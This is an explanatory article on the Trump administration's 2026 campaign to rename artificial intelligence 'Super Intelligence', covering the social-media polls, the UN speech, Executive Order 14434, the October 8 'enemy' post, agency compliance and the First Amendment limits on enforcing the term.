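# Trump's October 2026 statement that anyone who says "artificial intelligence" is "the enemy"

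## What do the two terms mean, and how did the renaming begin?

Since late September 2026 the United States government's official name for artificial intelligence (AI) has been "Super Intelligence", or SI. President Donald Trump announced the change in a speech at the United Nations on September 22, and an executive order for federal agencies followed a week later. On October 8 Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that the White House regards anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY!" One problem with the new name is that researchers had long used "superintelligence", usually as one word, for a machine far more capable than any human being.

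### The two terms

The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal. He wrote it with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon to get funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Histories of the subject usually start with that workshop, which took place in 1956. The proposal rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. McCarthy later explained that a new name also helped to keep the work separate from cybernetics, an existing field that studied feedback and control.

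"Artificial" in McCarthy's phrase means made by people. The word can also mean fake or insincere, and Trump's objection to the name depends on that second meaning.

The phrase became the name of a whole field and of nearly everything the field produces, from spam filters to the strongest chatbots. It doesn't indicate how capable a system is. The magazine WIRED counted about 7,420,000 results for the phrase on Google Scholar, an index of academic writing, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a press digest from Newsroom America. That count gives a rough idea of how settled the phrase had become.

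"Superintelligence" is a much narrower word. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, brought it to a general readership with the book *Superintelligence* (2014). His working definition is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that only equals a good professional does not qualify. Neither does Bostrom's own example, Deep Fritz, a program that plays superb chess but can do nothing else. The definition does not specify how such an intellect would be built or whether it would be conscious. Researchers generally place it a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common term for a system that can match people across the full range of mental work.

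Journalists covering the renaming used looser definitions. Walker (2026), in the Axios report *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, defined the term as intelligence that surpasses human capabilities. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026), in Tech Times UK, defined it as a hypothetical machine able to outdo people across a broad range of tasks. Both keep the comparison with humans but drop Bostrom's requirement that the margin be wide.

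AI companies were using the word "superintelligence" well before the White House did. Safe Superintelligence was founded in 2024 and Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*, Stan (2026) described the president's choice as a name borrowed from the labs. The change replaced the name of a field with a term for a very high level of ability. Whether current systems deserve that term is disputed.

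### A remark in July 2025

Trump's dislike of the name "artificial intelligence" predates the renaming campaign by more than a year. On July 23, 2025, he spoke to technology leaders and investors at the "Winning the AI Race" summit in Washington. Rozana Spokesman's *Why Donald Trump Wants To Rename AI?* (2025) gives the date, and TweakTown's *President Trump wants to rename 'Artificial Intelligence' to something else* names the summit.

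The objection seems to have occurred to Trump mid-speech. According to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*, he broke off to say that he could not stand the name, pointed to someone in the audience and asked whether they could "straighten that out". When people laughed, he said he meant it and that he disliked calling anything "artificial". He proposed "genius" or "pure genius" instead.

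At the time the remark could pass for a joke, and he did not pursue "genius" as an official name. The three executive orders he signed at the summit instead aimed to loosen AI regulation, and one of them targeted what he called "woke" AI.

Trump had, however, followed through on name changes before. In January 2025 he renamed the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" for federal agencies, and later that year he gave the Department of Defense the additional title "Department of War". *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026) lists Lake Ontario among the White House's later renaming targets.

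### The votes of September 19 and 20, 2026

The subject came up again during a tense time for AI policy. In early September, researchers at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that the technology was advancing in ways they did not fully understand, and people were protesting against data centers. More than a hundred House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the chamber's recess and hold a vote on AI legislation, as the Spanish news agency EFE reported in El Universal's *Trump mantiene encuesta sobre cambio de nombre de "inteligencia artificial"* (2026), but Johnson kept the recess.

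On Saturday, September 19, Trump wrote on Truth Social that many people find the words "Artificial Intelligence" inaccurate and "very ineloquent". He offered three replacements and asked his followers to vote: Superior Intelligence (SI), Extreme Intelligence (EI) and Supreme Intelligence, which would also have been SI. He put the same question on X. Tech Times UK published these counts four days later:

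| Platform | Votes | Superior | Extreme | Supreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Social | more than 64,000 | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| X | more than 226,000 | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.7% |

"Superior Intelligence" won the most votes on both platforms, but not a majority on either. These were open votes among people who follow the president online, so they are poor evidence of what the American public wanted, but they show that even this friendly audience had no clear favorite.

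The next day Trump dropped "Supreme Intelligence" and started a new vote between the other two. He said it was "losing badly" to both rivals, "probably because of its relationship to the Supreme Court". That matches the published counts on Truth Social but not on X, where more than three times as many people voted and "Supreme" finished second, ahead of "Extreme". Either he was going by Truth Social alone or the order on X changed later.

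Raw Story, a news site hostile to Trump, gives another explanation for the deletion. Its *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) reports that the option had angered some of Trump's religious supporters, who objected that God is the only supreme intelligence, and presents the new ballot as a response to them. The timing fits, but Trump mentioned only the court, and the option's weak showing on his own platform would have been reason enough to delete it.

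"Superior" also led the second vote. Raw Story reported a slim lead on Truth Social about an hour after voting opened, and Tech Times UK later reported that "Superior" was ahead on both platforms.

"Super Intelligence" was on neither of those ballots, so none of this explains where the name came from. The Stochastic Parrot's *Did "Super Intelligence" Win the Poll* (2026), an article that a language model wrote by comparing news reports, quotes two press accounts that cannot describe the same vote. The New Republic reported that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" by 30 percent, while The Washington Times reported that "super intelligence" had not been among the options.

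The Washington Times is right about the vote of September 19, because Trump's own post lists the three choices. The New Republic may be referring to another vote, between "super" and "superior", held between September 20 and the speech on September 22. Walker mentions "multiple polls" and says that "superior intelligence" won at least one of them. *Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'* (Jira, 2026), a Washington Post report, adds that both the White House and Trump had polled the public on X and Truth Social. A third vote is therefore possible but not confirmed. It is safe to say that "Superior" won the vote that also offered "Extreme" and "Supreme", and that Trump then announced a different word.

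### The United Nations speech

Trump made the announcement on Tuesday, September 22, at the UN General Assembly in New York. *Media Monitor* mistakenly dates the speech to September 23. The Associated Press (AP) gives September 22, and Walker and Stan both published reports on it that day.

About half an hour in, after a passage on immigration, he turned to AI. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) has the longest transcript. He began by rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence, and interrupted himself to add that it was "hereinafter officially called super intelligence". His reason was that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, "and it is not fake. It's actually amazing."

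He then instructed that all United States documents, "and hopefully the world's", use the "much more accurate term super" from that point on. He also gave the abbreviation, SI, and sounded unsure that it would catch on. "Let's see if I have any power," he told the delegates. "Maybe I do and maybe I don't."

Trump had not fully switched terms himself. A little later he said that whoever wins AI wins, then corrected himself to "SI". He described people who warn about the technology as saying that "AI is going to kill us all", and compared their warnings to climate change and the "Russia, Russia, Russia hoax". The weekend before, he had proposed a new government body called "AI Force".

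Stan found no official White House transcript on the day, and news organizations transcribed some phrases differently. The Hill had "globality scheme" where most others had "globalist scheme". The wording of the sentence about United States documents is more certain, because several outlets reported it in nearly the same words.

Trump was already using the new name in a public argument about regulation, to answer people who wanted the technology slowed down. He promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in", though he also said that the Department of Justice would watch it closely and that law enforcement could step in if necessary. He said the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. Stan cites the technology writer Lance Ulanoff, who thought the new name mattered less than Trump's opposition to regulation of AI by the United States or anyone else.

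The announcement's legal force was unclear at first. The original headline on Walker's report said that Trump "orders" the rebrand, but the AP could not tell that day whether an order existed. Tech Times UK noted that a speech about the wording of government documents does not make the new term the technology's legal name across the country. It was also unclear whether Trump had meant to invoke the older technical idea of superintelligence. Axios asked the White House but had received no answer when it published.

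### The State Department email

Later on September 22, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, emailed employees of the Bureau of International Organization Affairs, which runs the American diplomatic missions to UN agencies and other multilateral bodies. The AP obtained the email the next day and described it in a story that ABC News published as *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026).

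Its title was "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI". Drager asked staff to replace every reference to "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the bureau's "documents and positions", and told them that "SI" would appear in all remarks and press material from then on. The only authority Drager gave in the quoted passage was "the president's remarks at the GA [General Assembly] today".

The email covered a single bureau. On September 23 the AP could not establish whether other parts of the State Department, or other agencies, had sent anything similar. The bureau was still an important place to start, because its staff draft what American diplomats say about AI to other countries, and Trump had just said he hoped they would copy him.

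American representatives used the new term in public almost at once, saying "SI" at a UN Security Council discussion of AI on September 23. Technology executives at the meeting urged the council to rein in the technology. The AP also pointed out that Trump's four-day-old "AI Force" would probably have to become the "SI Force" if other agencies received the same instruction.

The speech gave agencies no written definition of the new term. On September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence".

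## What did Trump write on October 8, and how was it understood?

On Thursday, October 8, nine days after signing the order, Trump wrote one sentence about the new name on Truth Social. He wrote that "The White House considers anyone that uses the term, 'Artificial Intelligence,'" to be "THE ENEMY!" and called Super Intelligence the "highly accepted new and more accurate term". He signed it with his title and full name.

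The wording is not in dispute, as *Trump* (Scribner, 2026), in Axios, and *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House* (De La Garza, 2026), in Raw Story, quoted it in the same words on October 8. *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), published in The Next Web on October 9, also dates the statement to October 8, referring to it as "yesterday's post".

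At a summit in Washington that day, Trump gave national science honors to Elon Musk, Michael Dell, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand*. Musk had already said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI.

### Three claims in one sentence

Trump's description of the new name as "highly accepted" was wrong as an account of general usage. He had announced the name only sixteen days earlier, and the White House itself had not finished switching. Its AI website was still at AI.gov. The name did have some prominent supporters, including Musk and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who had told Fox News that he liked it. Stanciuc called the claim "more than disputed". By October 27, Trump himself had hedged it, writing that virtually everyone else was using the name "or soon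 will be".

He had been calling the name "more accurate" since the United Nations speech, and he added no new argument for it on October 8.

The word "enemy" was new. Until then the campaign had been about which words the government would use. The harshest phrase in the naming order, that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, was an instruction to officials about vocabulary. In the post, Trump condemned people for saying "artificial intelligence", and he applied this to "anyone", not only federal employees.

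### What Trump left out

Stanciuc noted that Trump did not say what would happen to people or firms that kept using the old term, and Scribner pointed out that the naming order contains no penalty either. Trump cited no law, announced no new measure, and gave no reason for posting the sentence that day.

It is also unclear whom he meant. The phrase "as opposed to" suggests people who know about the new name and refuse to use it, but he did not identify any. He can hardly have meant everyone who says "artificial intelligence", since that would include nearly every computer scientist, most members of Congress, the White House staff who maintained AI.gov, and Trump himself, who had said "AI" several times in the speech that announced the new name.

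He attributed the view to "the White House" rather than to himself, which made the sentence look like an official position. No official backed it up that day. Axios asked the White House for comment on Thursday, and Scribner reported no response.

### A joke or a provocation

Some of Trump's own supporters hoped he was joking. Raw Story's *'What has happened to you?'* (2026) collected replies to the post from Truth Social users, several of whom described themselves as longtime admirers. One wrote, "Please tell me this is a joke!" Another wrote that she was a Christian who had voted for him and that she was not the enemy. To her, the label was like an accusation of treason. She also dismissed the renaming as "putting lipstick on a pig" because she wanted the government to regulate the technology immediately.

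Other replies were more practical. One user told the president that there were more important issues to deal with, and a veteran asked whether he was trying to lose the midterm elections, then less than four weeks away. Another user pointed out that Truth Social's own search function was labeled "AI".

The replies show that some people who liked Trump took the word "enemy" personally, and that even the user who hoped it was a joke was not sure. Raw Story, a site hostile to Trump, called this a revolt in its headline. That is too strong, because the site picked a handful of replies out of a long thread and gave no count of the favorable ones.

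There is better evidence that Trump was joking than their hopes. The sentence is absurd if taken literally, and Trump attached no consequence to it. He had been playful about the name before, when he wondered aloud at the United Nations whether he had "any power" to make it stick. Members of his cabinet have sometimes treated the subject lightly too. On November 13, with flights halted across the country, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin about the possibility of an AI-related error. Mullin first corrected the reporter, saying, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Hendrix (2026) wrote that Mullin "almost seemed to be joking".

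Hendrix then asked the same question about the whole campaign and concluded from its persistence that Trump is serious. After the July 2025 complaint, Trump suggested "supreme intelligence" that December while signing an order against state AI laws. The polls, the speech and the naming order followed in September 2026, and several of his industry allies then took up the term.

This is good evidence that Trump is serious about the new name. It is much weaker evidence that he meant "enemy" literally, since someone can be serious about a name and still exaggerate about the people who don't use it. But Trump does not appear to have withdrawn the word or said he was joking, although he had plenty of chances in the following weeks.

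### A test of loyalty

Three days after the post, the technology writer M.G. Siegler offered a different interpretation on the website Spyglass. Siegler (2026), *SIgh*, describes the new name as a "litmus test of fealty" to Trump, under which executives who use it in public are safe and those who don't are the enemy. On this view, it matters little whether Trump was exaggerating, because either way the executives learn which word pleases him.

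Siegler thinks that the heads of large technology companies have little choice, since Trump can hurt their businesses and their shareholders. Apple's Tim Cook, the cautionary example, had spent years cultivating the president. In Siegler's telling, Cook skipped one foreign trip that Trump wanted company on, and Trump was soon saying "I had a little problem with Tim Cook". Cook later gave him a golden gift in the Oval Office, in front of cameras.

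Siegler's best evidence about the word itself is a blog post by Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. The roughly 500-word post contains "Super Intelligence" four times, including once in the title, but does not contain "AI".

None of this proves a motive. Siegler infers one from behavior, and some executives gave their own reasons. Bezos told Fox News that "artificial" is "not a very flattering thing". That is close to Trump's complaint, and Bezos may be sincere.

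A later comparison gives Siegler some support. On November 2, MIT Technology Review published "Here's who is falling in line for Trump's 'Super Intelligence' loyalty test". Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) summarizes the article, which cited a CNBC analysis of companies' third-quarter earnings calls. Microsoft's executives said "AI" on theirs. If the company had simply come to think the new name was better, we would expect its executives to use it there too. Using the name in a public essay but not on an earnings call looks more like a signal, though this is only one company and the speakers may just have kept to old habits.

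MIT Technology Review was more cautious than Siegler and worried only that the name could become a political loyalty test. The precedent it had in mind was the administration's decision to bar the Associated Press from some White House press events after the agency did not adopt "Gulf of America". But the magazine also reported that Newsmax, a broadcaster generally friendly to Trump, was not using "Super Intelligence". Keeping the old term is therefore a poor sign of disloyalty, however Trump interprets it.

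Few people, if any, seem to have defended the post itself. Hendrix reported that Huang defended the new name and Trump's reasons for it in a Bloomberg interview on October 14, and Musk wrote that the name was "better". Neither is on record as agreeing that people who prefer "artificial intelligence" are enemies.

### A threat to critics and the press

On October 8, almost the only reason to read the post as a threat was the word "enemy". One supporter whom Raw Story quoted raised a constitutional objection, respectfully asking the president how his statement avoided "compelling speech". Compelled speech is the legal term for the government forcing people to say something. But Trump had not ordered the public to say anything, and the naming order binds only federal agencies.

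His next statements gave more reason for the worry. On Tuesday, October 27, he asked on Truth Social when The Wall Street Journal would start using SI instead of AI, which he called "a very bad and inaccurate name". He then promised, "In short order, we will be officially BANNING the term", and said the ban would apply "in all relevant documents, and everything else".

Silverman (2026), in *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"*, reported in Newsweek that the president "is officially banning" the terms. This slightly overstates the post, because Trump wrote about something he was going to do. How far he meant to go depends on two vague phrases. "All relevant documents" could simply mean the federal papers that the naming order already covered. "Everything else" has no obvious limit, and people outside government understandably noticed it in a post that began with a complaint about a newspaper. MIT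 Technology Review took the post as a hint that a new rule would go further than the order.

The White House gave Newsweek a much milder account the same day. Spokesperson Liz Huston said that the United States leads the world in Super Intelligence and that the federal government's name for the technology should convey its "full promise and opportunities". Huston added that the name reinforces the administration's focus on innovation, a stronger economy and better lives for Americans. Huston spoke only of what the federal government should call the technology and did not mention the Journal, a ban or enemies. The statement is the closest thing to an official explanation that followed the October 8 post.

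Trump returned to the subject on Saturday, November 28, in two posts that are difficult to reconcile. Talking Points Memo timed them one minute apart. In the first, he complained that Fox News and the Journal never used his term, "but that's OK", because Super Intelligence would always win out. In the second, he complained that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "Artificial", asked someone to correct her, and announced that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory".

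The SEC was an odd choice because it regulates financial markets. *Confused Trump Tells Fox Host Feds Are Watching Her Words* (Ornedo, 2026), in The Daily Beast, pointed out that the agency has little power over broadcast networks, whose licenses and standards are handled by the Federal Communications Commission. Trump did not specify how far the requirement would reach or how the SEC would enforce it, according to Mollman's Newsweek report *Fox News’ Brit Hume Rebukes Trump Over Demand to Rename AI*. He may have been thinking of company filings and mixed that idea up with his annoyance at Bream. Charles Gasparino, a correspondent at Fox Business, guessed that the administration might turn the name into a corporate disclosure rule, and called the idea "an idiotic waste of time".

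Several conservatives objected. Brit Hume, the chief political analyst at Fox News, wrote on X that Trump could use his own term, that everyone else could keep theirs, and that "no government agency can make any name for it mandatory". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman, invoked the First Amendment in a post that repeated "Artificial Intelligence" several times. Doug Stafford, a longtime adviser to Republican Senator Rand Paul, complained of an attempt "to mandate speech". Others on the right found the demand more silly than dangerous. The radio host Erick Erickson called it "Latinx for Republicans", a reference to the gender-neutral term for Latinos that many conservatives mock.

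Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, went furthest, calling the push "blatantly authoritarian". It took the danger to listed companies more seriously than the danger to Fox News, because the SEC might be able to pressure companies over what they write in their filings.

All of these critics were responding to the word "mandatory", seven weeks after the October post. The October post insulted people but threatened no consequence, so it is weak evidence of a plan to punish anyone. The November post is stronger evidence because Trump named an official and promised a requirement, but a minute earlier he had written that it was "OK" for two news organizations to ignore him. Mollman still left open whether Trump intended to go beyond encouraging private use of the name.

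The three interpretations are also more compatible than their holders sometimes suggest. Trump may well have been exaggerating on October 8, but an executive with business before the government could still read the exaggeration as advice, and a reporter who remembered the Associated Press case had some reason to read it as a warning. Of the three, the loyalty test is best supported by what people did, at least among technology executives.

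### "Too super"

Trump sounded more relaxed on Friday, December 4. He said he liked "super intelligence" better than the old name, and repeated that the technology is not artificial but super. He added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that," before insisting that it was "indeed super". Giella (2026) reported the remarks for Newsweek in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

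The qualification is small, but it is hard to reconcile with what he told the United Nations in September, when he compared warnings about AI to a hoax and promised not to rein the technology in. Here he admitted, using his own promotional word for AI, that there could be too much of it. He did not say what being careful would involve.

He also made a more modest claim about the name's popularity. In October he had called the name "highly accepted", but now he said only that "people are calling it that". In the remarks that Giella quoted, he did not mention people who weren't using it.

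## What does the executive order require, and have federal agencies followed it?

The only legal document behind these statements is Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29. The official copy is the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, printed it on October 2. Technology executives signed a separate accord with the White House the day Trump signed the order, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

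An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the departments and agencies under him. He can use one to decide how officials write, as this order does, but he can't use one to amend a law passed by Congress, so the laws about AI remain the same.

### What agencies have to do

The order's stated purpose, as quoted by Giella, is to adopt a name that will "reflect the transformative capabilities of these technologies". The White House argues that the strongest current systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and far exceed what people had in mind when they first used the old name.

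Trump did put the name "Super Intelligence" to a public vote. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The New Republic gave the same margin of 30 percentage points, so the two accounts very probably describe the same vote. But Stanciuc places the vote after the United Nations speech. If that is right, Trump's followers approved a name he had already announced. According to Stanciuc, the order cites no other consultation.

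The order's central instruction is that the executive branch "shall use" the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old ones. The full sentence appears in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page on a small website that checks public statements against later documents. The instruction applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other "non-statutory" documents, meaning those that are not themselves laws. Compton called SI the government's "preferred term", which is milder than "shall".

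The same sentence adds that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". Read strictly, this could stop an official from answering a letter about artificial intelligence. But the law often requires agencies to consider what people send them, and the law overrides the order. In practice, the government seems to have corrected people who use the old terms rather than ignored them. Mullin corrected a journalist on November 13, and the chatbot on the government website America.gov corrected an Axios reporter.

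*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that agencies have to make the change only to the "maximum extent permitted by law", so they must keep the old words where a statute requires them. For example, an official can use "Super Intelligence" when writing to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee but can't rename the committee, because Congress created it by law. Stanciuc took the "maximum extent" wording as an admission that the order may not reach very far, but it is weak evidence for that because presidents routinely put similar wording in their orders.

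The order also applies only to new documents. Existing statutes, regulations, presidential actions, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them, and so do other documents that agencies have already issued. For example, a 2025 grant for artificial intelligence research would keep its title and terms, but a November 2026 press release about it should call the subject Super Intelligence.

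Inside the Suits noticed that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order applies the new name retroactively. It mentions a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the renaming, and the previous administration's "SI policies", but keeps the original title of "America's AI Action Plan". The order did not require the White House to rename the earlier framework, and the new title makes the document harder to find.

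Axios reported that the order contains no penalty, and Wiley Rein and other lawyers who summarized it list none. Supervisors can still use their ordinary workplace authority to discipline an employee who ignores an instruction, but that depends on what each agency tells its staff.

Agencies also have no deadline for switching. Inside the Suits concluded that a government page using the old name "has broken nothing", and that counting such pages measures how quickly agencies are switching, not whether they are obeying the order. That is fair for a page from 2025, but less convincing for a press release that an agency wrote two months after the order.

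### The definition in the order

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already classes as artificial intelligence. That definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and is now in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code.

In *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, the U.S. Code defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that works toward goals people have set and can predict, recommend or decide things in ways that affect a physical or virtual setting. The system uses inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

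Even a spam filter meets the statute's definition of AI. People set its objective, and it uses a model of junk mail to predict from an email's text whether the message is junk. Since September 29, it has therefore also been Super Intelligence in the language of the executive branch. The definition sets no minimum level of ability and includes no comparison with human beings, although that comparison is central to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

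Trump's reuse of the old definition avoided immediate legal confusion, because a regulation about AI and a press release about SI still refer to the same systems. Under a new definition, agencies would have had to work out which of their programs dealt with SI and which dealt only with AI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called the immediate change "linguistic".

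Dickey, a lawyer who advises on privacy and AI, still expected practical trouble for organizations that deal with the government. They may read "SI" in an agency's guidance while state laws and their own contracts, internal policies and supplier questionnaires continue to say "AI". Dickey did not think every reference needed changing. The harder task is to keep track of whether the two terms mean the same thing in each document.

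Wiley Rein had a similar concern about international industry standards and companies' compliance programs. Suppose a company promises a federal customer an annual review of its "SI systems". Under the order's definition, the promise covers every spam filter and sales forecast that meets the statutory test, but an engineer who knows the older technical meaning of superintelligence might reasonably answer that the company has none. The contract's drafters can prevent this mistake by citing section 9401(3), if they anticipate it.

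### The proposal due on November 28

The borrowed definition may be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until Saturday, November 28, to submit proposed legislation that would define Super Intelligence in federal law. Kratsios was also to consult other agencies as appropriate, address possible changes to the statutory definition of AI, and recommend any further action the president might need to take.

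This leaves room for very different proposals. Kratsios could ask Congress to replace the words "artificial intelligence" in the statute and keep the definition that follows them, so the laws would cover exactly what they cover now. He could instead propose a definition that requires a certain level of ability, closer to the older meaning of superintelligence. That definition would exclude the spam filter, and Congress would have to decide whether programs that now cover all AI should continue to do so.

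The second course would take a lot of work. Wiley Rein lists several laws that a new definition could affect, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. Other laws on its list authorize standards work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

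Wiley Rein thought any proposed definition would likely be based on the points Kratsios made in a speech to the UN Security Council on September 23. Kratsios presented advances in SI as an opportunity for economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. He also described American work on model testing, cybersecurity coordination and law enforcement against harmful uses.

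That seems optimistic. The speech is a good guide to what the administration wants to do about the technology, but none of those points helps decide which systems count as SI. Kratsios's views are all compatible with either a broad or a narrow definition.

No public sign of a proposal had appeared by early December. About a week after the deadline, Giella still gave the borrowed definition of Super Intelligence. Kratsios may have met the deadline anyway, because he was to submit the proposal to Trump, who could keep it private indefinitely. A new definition would need an act of Congress to become law.

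### The promised ban

Trump's October 27 promise to officially ban the old terms also seems to have produced nothing formal. Inside the Suits pointed out that the September order already directed agencies to stop using them, and that Trump did not name a document that would contain the ban. On November 28, he still described a mandatory term as something to come. In early December, Giella also treated the September order as the rule in force.

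Unless an unpublished instruction from Trump comes to light, agencies have the same duties and exemptions that they had on September 29.

### The White House's own websites

The White House was slow to change its own websites. Inside the Suits loaded the same pages several times in October and recorded the wording:

| Date | White House home page | AI.gov |
|---|---|---|
| October 2 | Menu item "Lead the World in AI"; no mention of Super Intelligence | "AI" 45 times; "Super Intelligence" never |
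| October 5 | Still "Lead the World in AI"; no mention of Super Intelligence | No count |
| October 29 | Menu item "Lead the World in SI"; one "AI.Gov" link left | New title beginning "SI.gov"; "AI" never |

The Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, has a copy of AI.gov from October 8 with the original title. The White House therefore changed the site in the three weeks after Trump's "enemy" post, but the timing doesn't prove that the post prompted the change.

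Press release writers had adopted the new name much sooner. A White House statement of October 4 about an international science agreement uses it seven times and never uses the old one. The next day, the home page still had "Lead the World in AI" in its menu. This looks like a delay in updating web pages and gives no reason to suspect that staff were resisting the change.

Trump also renamed the "AI Force" he had proposed in September, announcing it on October 4 as the "Super Intelligence Force". He chose four officials to lead it: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce.

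### Agencies that switched

NIST, which develops voluntary standards that companies use to manage the risks of their AI systems, was among the first agencies to respond publicly. By October 2 it had posted a notice that it was "working to update its communications to incorporate the term". "Incorporate" is a cautious word, since the agency had been told to replace one name with another. NIST may have chosen it because many of the companies and standards bodies it works with still say AI. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, also posted a notice.

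On October 6, the Justice Department told its lawyers to use the new name in court filings "when appropriate". The qualification makes sense because lawyers must quote statutes, contracts and witnesses verbatim, and judges don't have to adopt the president's vocabulary. By early December, the department's website also carried guidance on corporate compliance from a Super Intelligence Task Force. New bodies can use the name easily because they have no earlier title to replace.

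On October 16, Dinner (2026) used internal documents and recordings of meetings to describe how NASA was changing its communications and digital systems. Senior officials were pushing staff to work faster, and some employees were concerned. The article's headline, *"We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself"*, refers to Jared Isaacman.

NASA hurried even though the order set no deadline. Its leaders could have let the old name disappear gradually as staff wrote new documents and replaced old pages. Changing digital systems also takes more care than changing press releases, because other software may depend on an existing label or web address. Trump's October 8 post, eight days before the NASA story, added an insult but did not set a deadline either. Isaacman's reasons are unclear, but an agency head who wants the president's approval has an obvious motive to finish early.

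The State Department first instructed a single bureau to make the change, in the September 22 email that the Associated Press obtained. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported on October 20 that an internal cable had extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles across the department. The cable exempted legal language and historical records, as the order does.

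Wiley Rein predicted that the term would soon appear in procurement documents, and a federal immigration agency later asked for "SI-powered" surveillance. Under the order's definition, that phrase covers ordinary software that recognizes faces or predicts where someone might be, though no product would have qualified under the older technical meaning.

### Old and mixed wording

Giella judged in early December that officials had "mostly" complied. But the exceptions were spread across some of the largest departments, and both names often appeared on the same page.

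The State Department's page about Pax Silica, for example, introduces this American-led initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". Giella found the term "AI" four times further down the page. The department's own cable had covered websites since October, but the staff who maintain the page appear to have updated only the introduction.

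The Department of Energy said its new awards under the Genesis Mission, its program for using AI in scientific research, aimed to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". But half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS) and the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO).

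Calling these names disobedience would be harsh, because researchers may well have chosen them before the order, and replacing "AI" with "SI" would spoil the acronyms. The department used the new term in the rest of the announcement, which it wrote itself.

The FTC and the Department of Health and Human Services also issued releases with old or mixed wording. The FTC's lapse is more awkward because its chairman is one of the four officials Trump chose to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Old or mixed wording also appeared in connection with Project Meridian at the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's research chief is another of the four officials.

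Another problem for the Pentagon is that its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has the old name in its title. The office was still appearing under that title on November 18, when *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) covered the consequences for the military. The order's list of documents does not mention office names. The State Department chose to include official titles in its cable, and other departments can do the same unless Congress has fixed a name by law.

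## Can people outside the government be punished for saying "artificial intelligence"?

The naming order applies only to the executive branch, so it can't be used to punish people outside the government. No federal statute forbids saying "artificial intelligence", and one that did would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. The harder cases involve benefits that officials grant at their discretion, such as a seat on Air Force One, a contract or a research grant. Courts protect some of these much better than others.

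### The government's words and everyone else's

Under the government-speech doctrine, a government speaking for itself is "entitled to say what it wishes", a phrase Silverman quotes from the Constitution Annotated, an official guide to constitutional case law. A president can therefore decide what term a NASA press release uses for a chatbot. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, so a NASA press officer has to write "Super Intelligence" at work but can say "AI" off duty.

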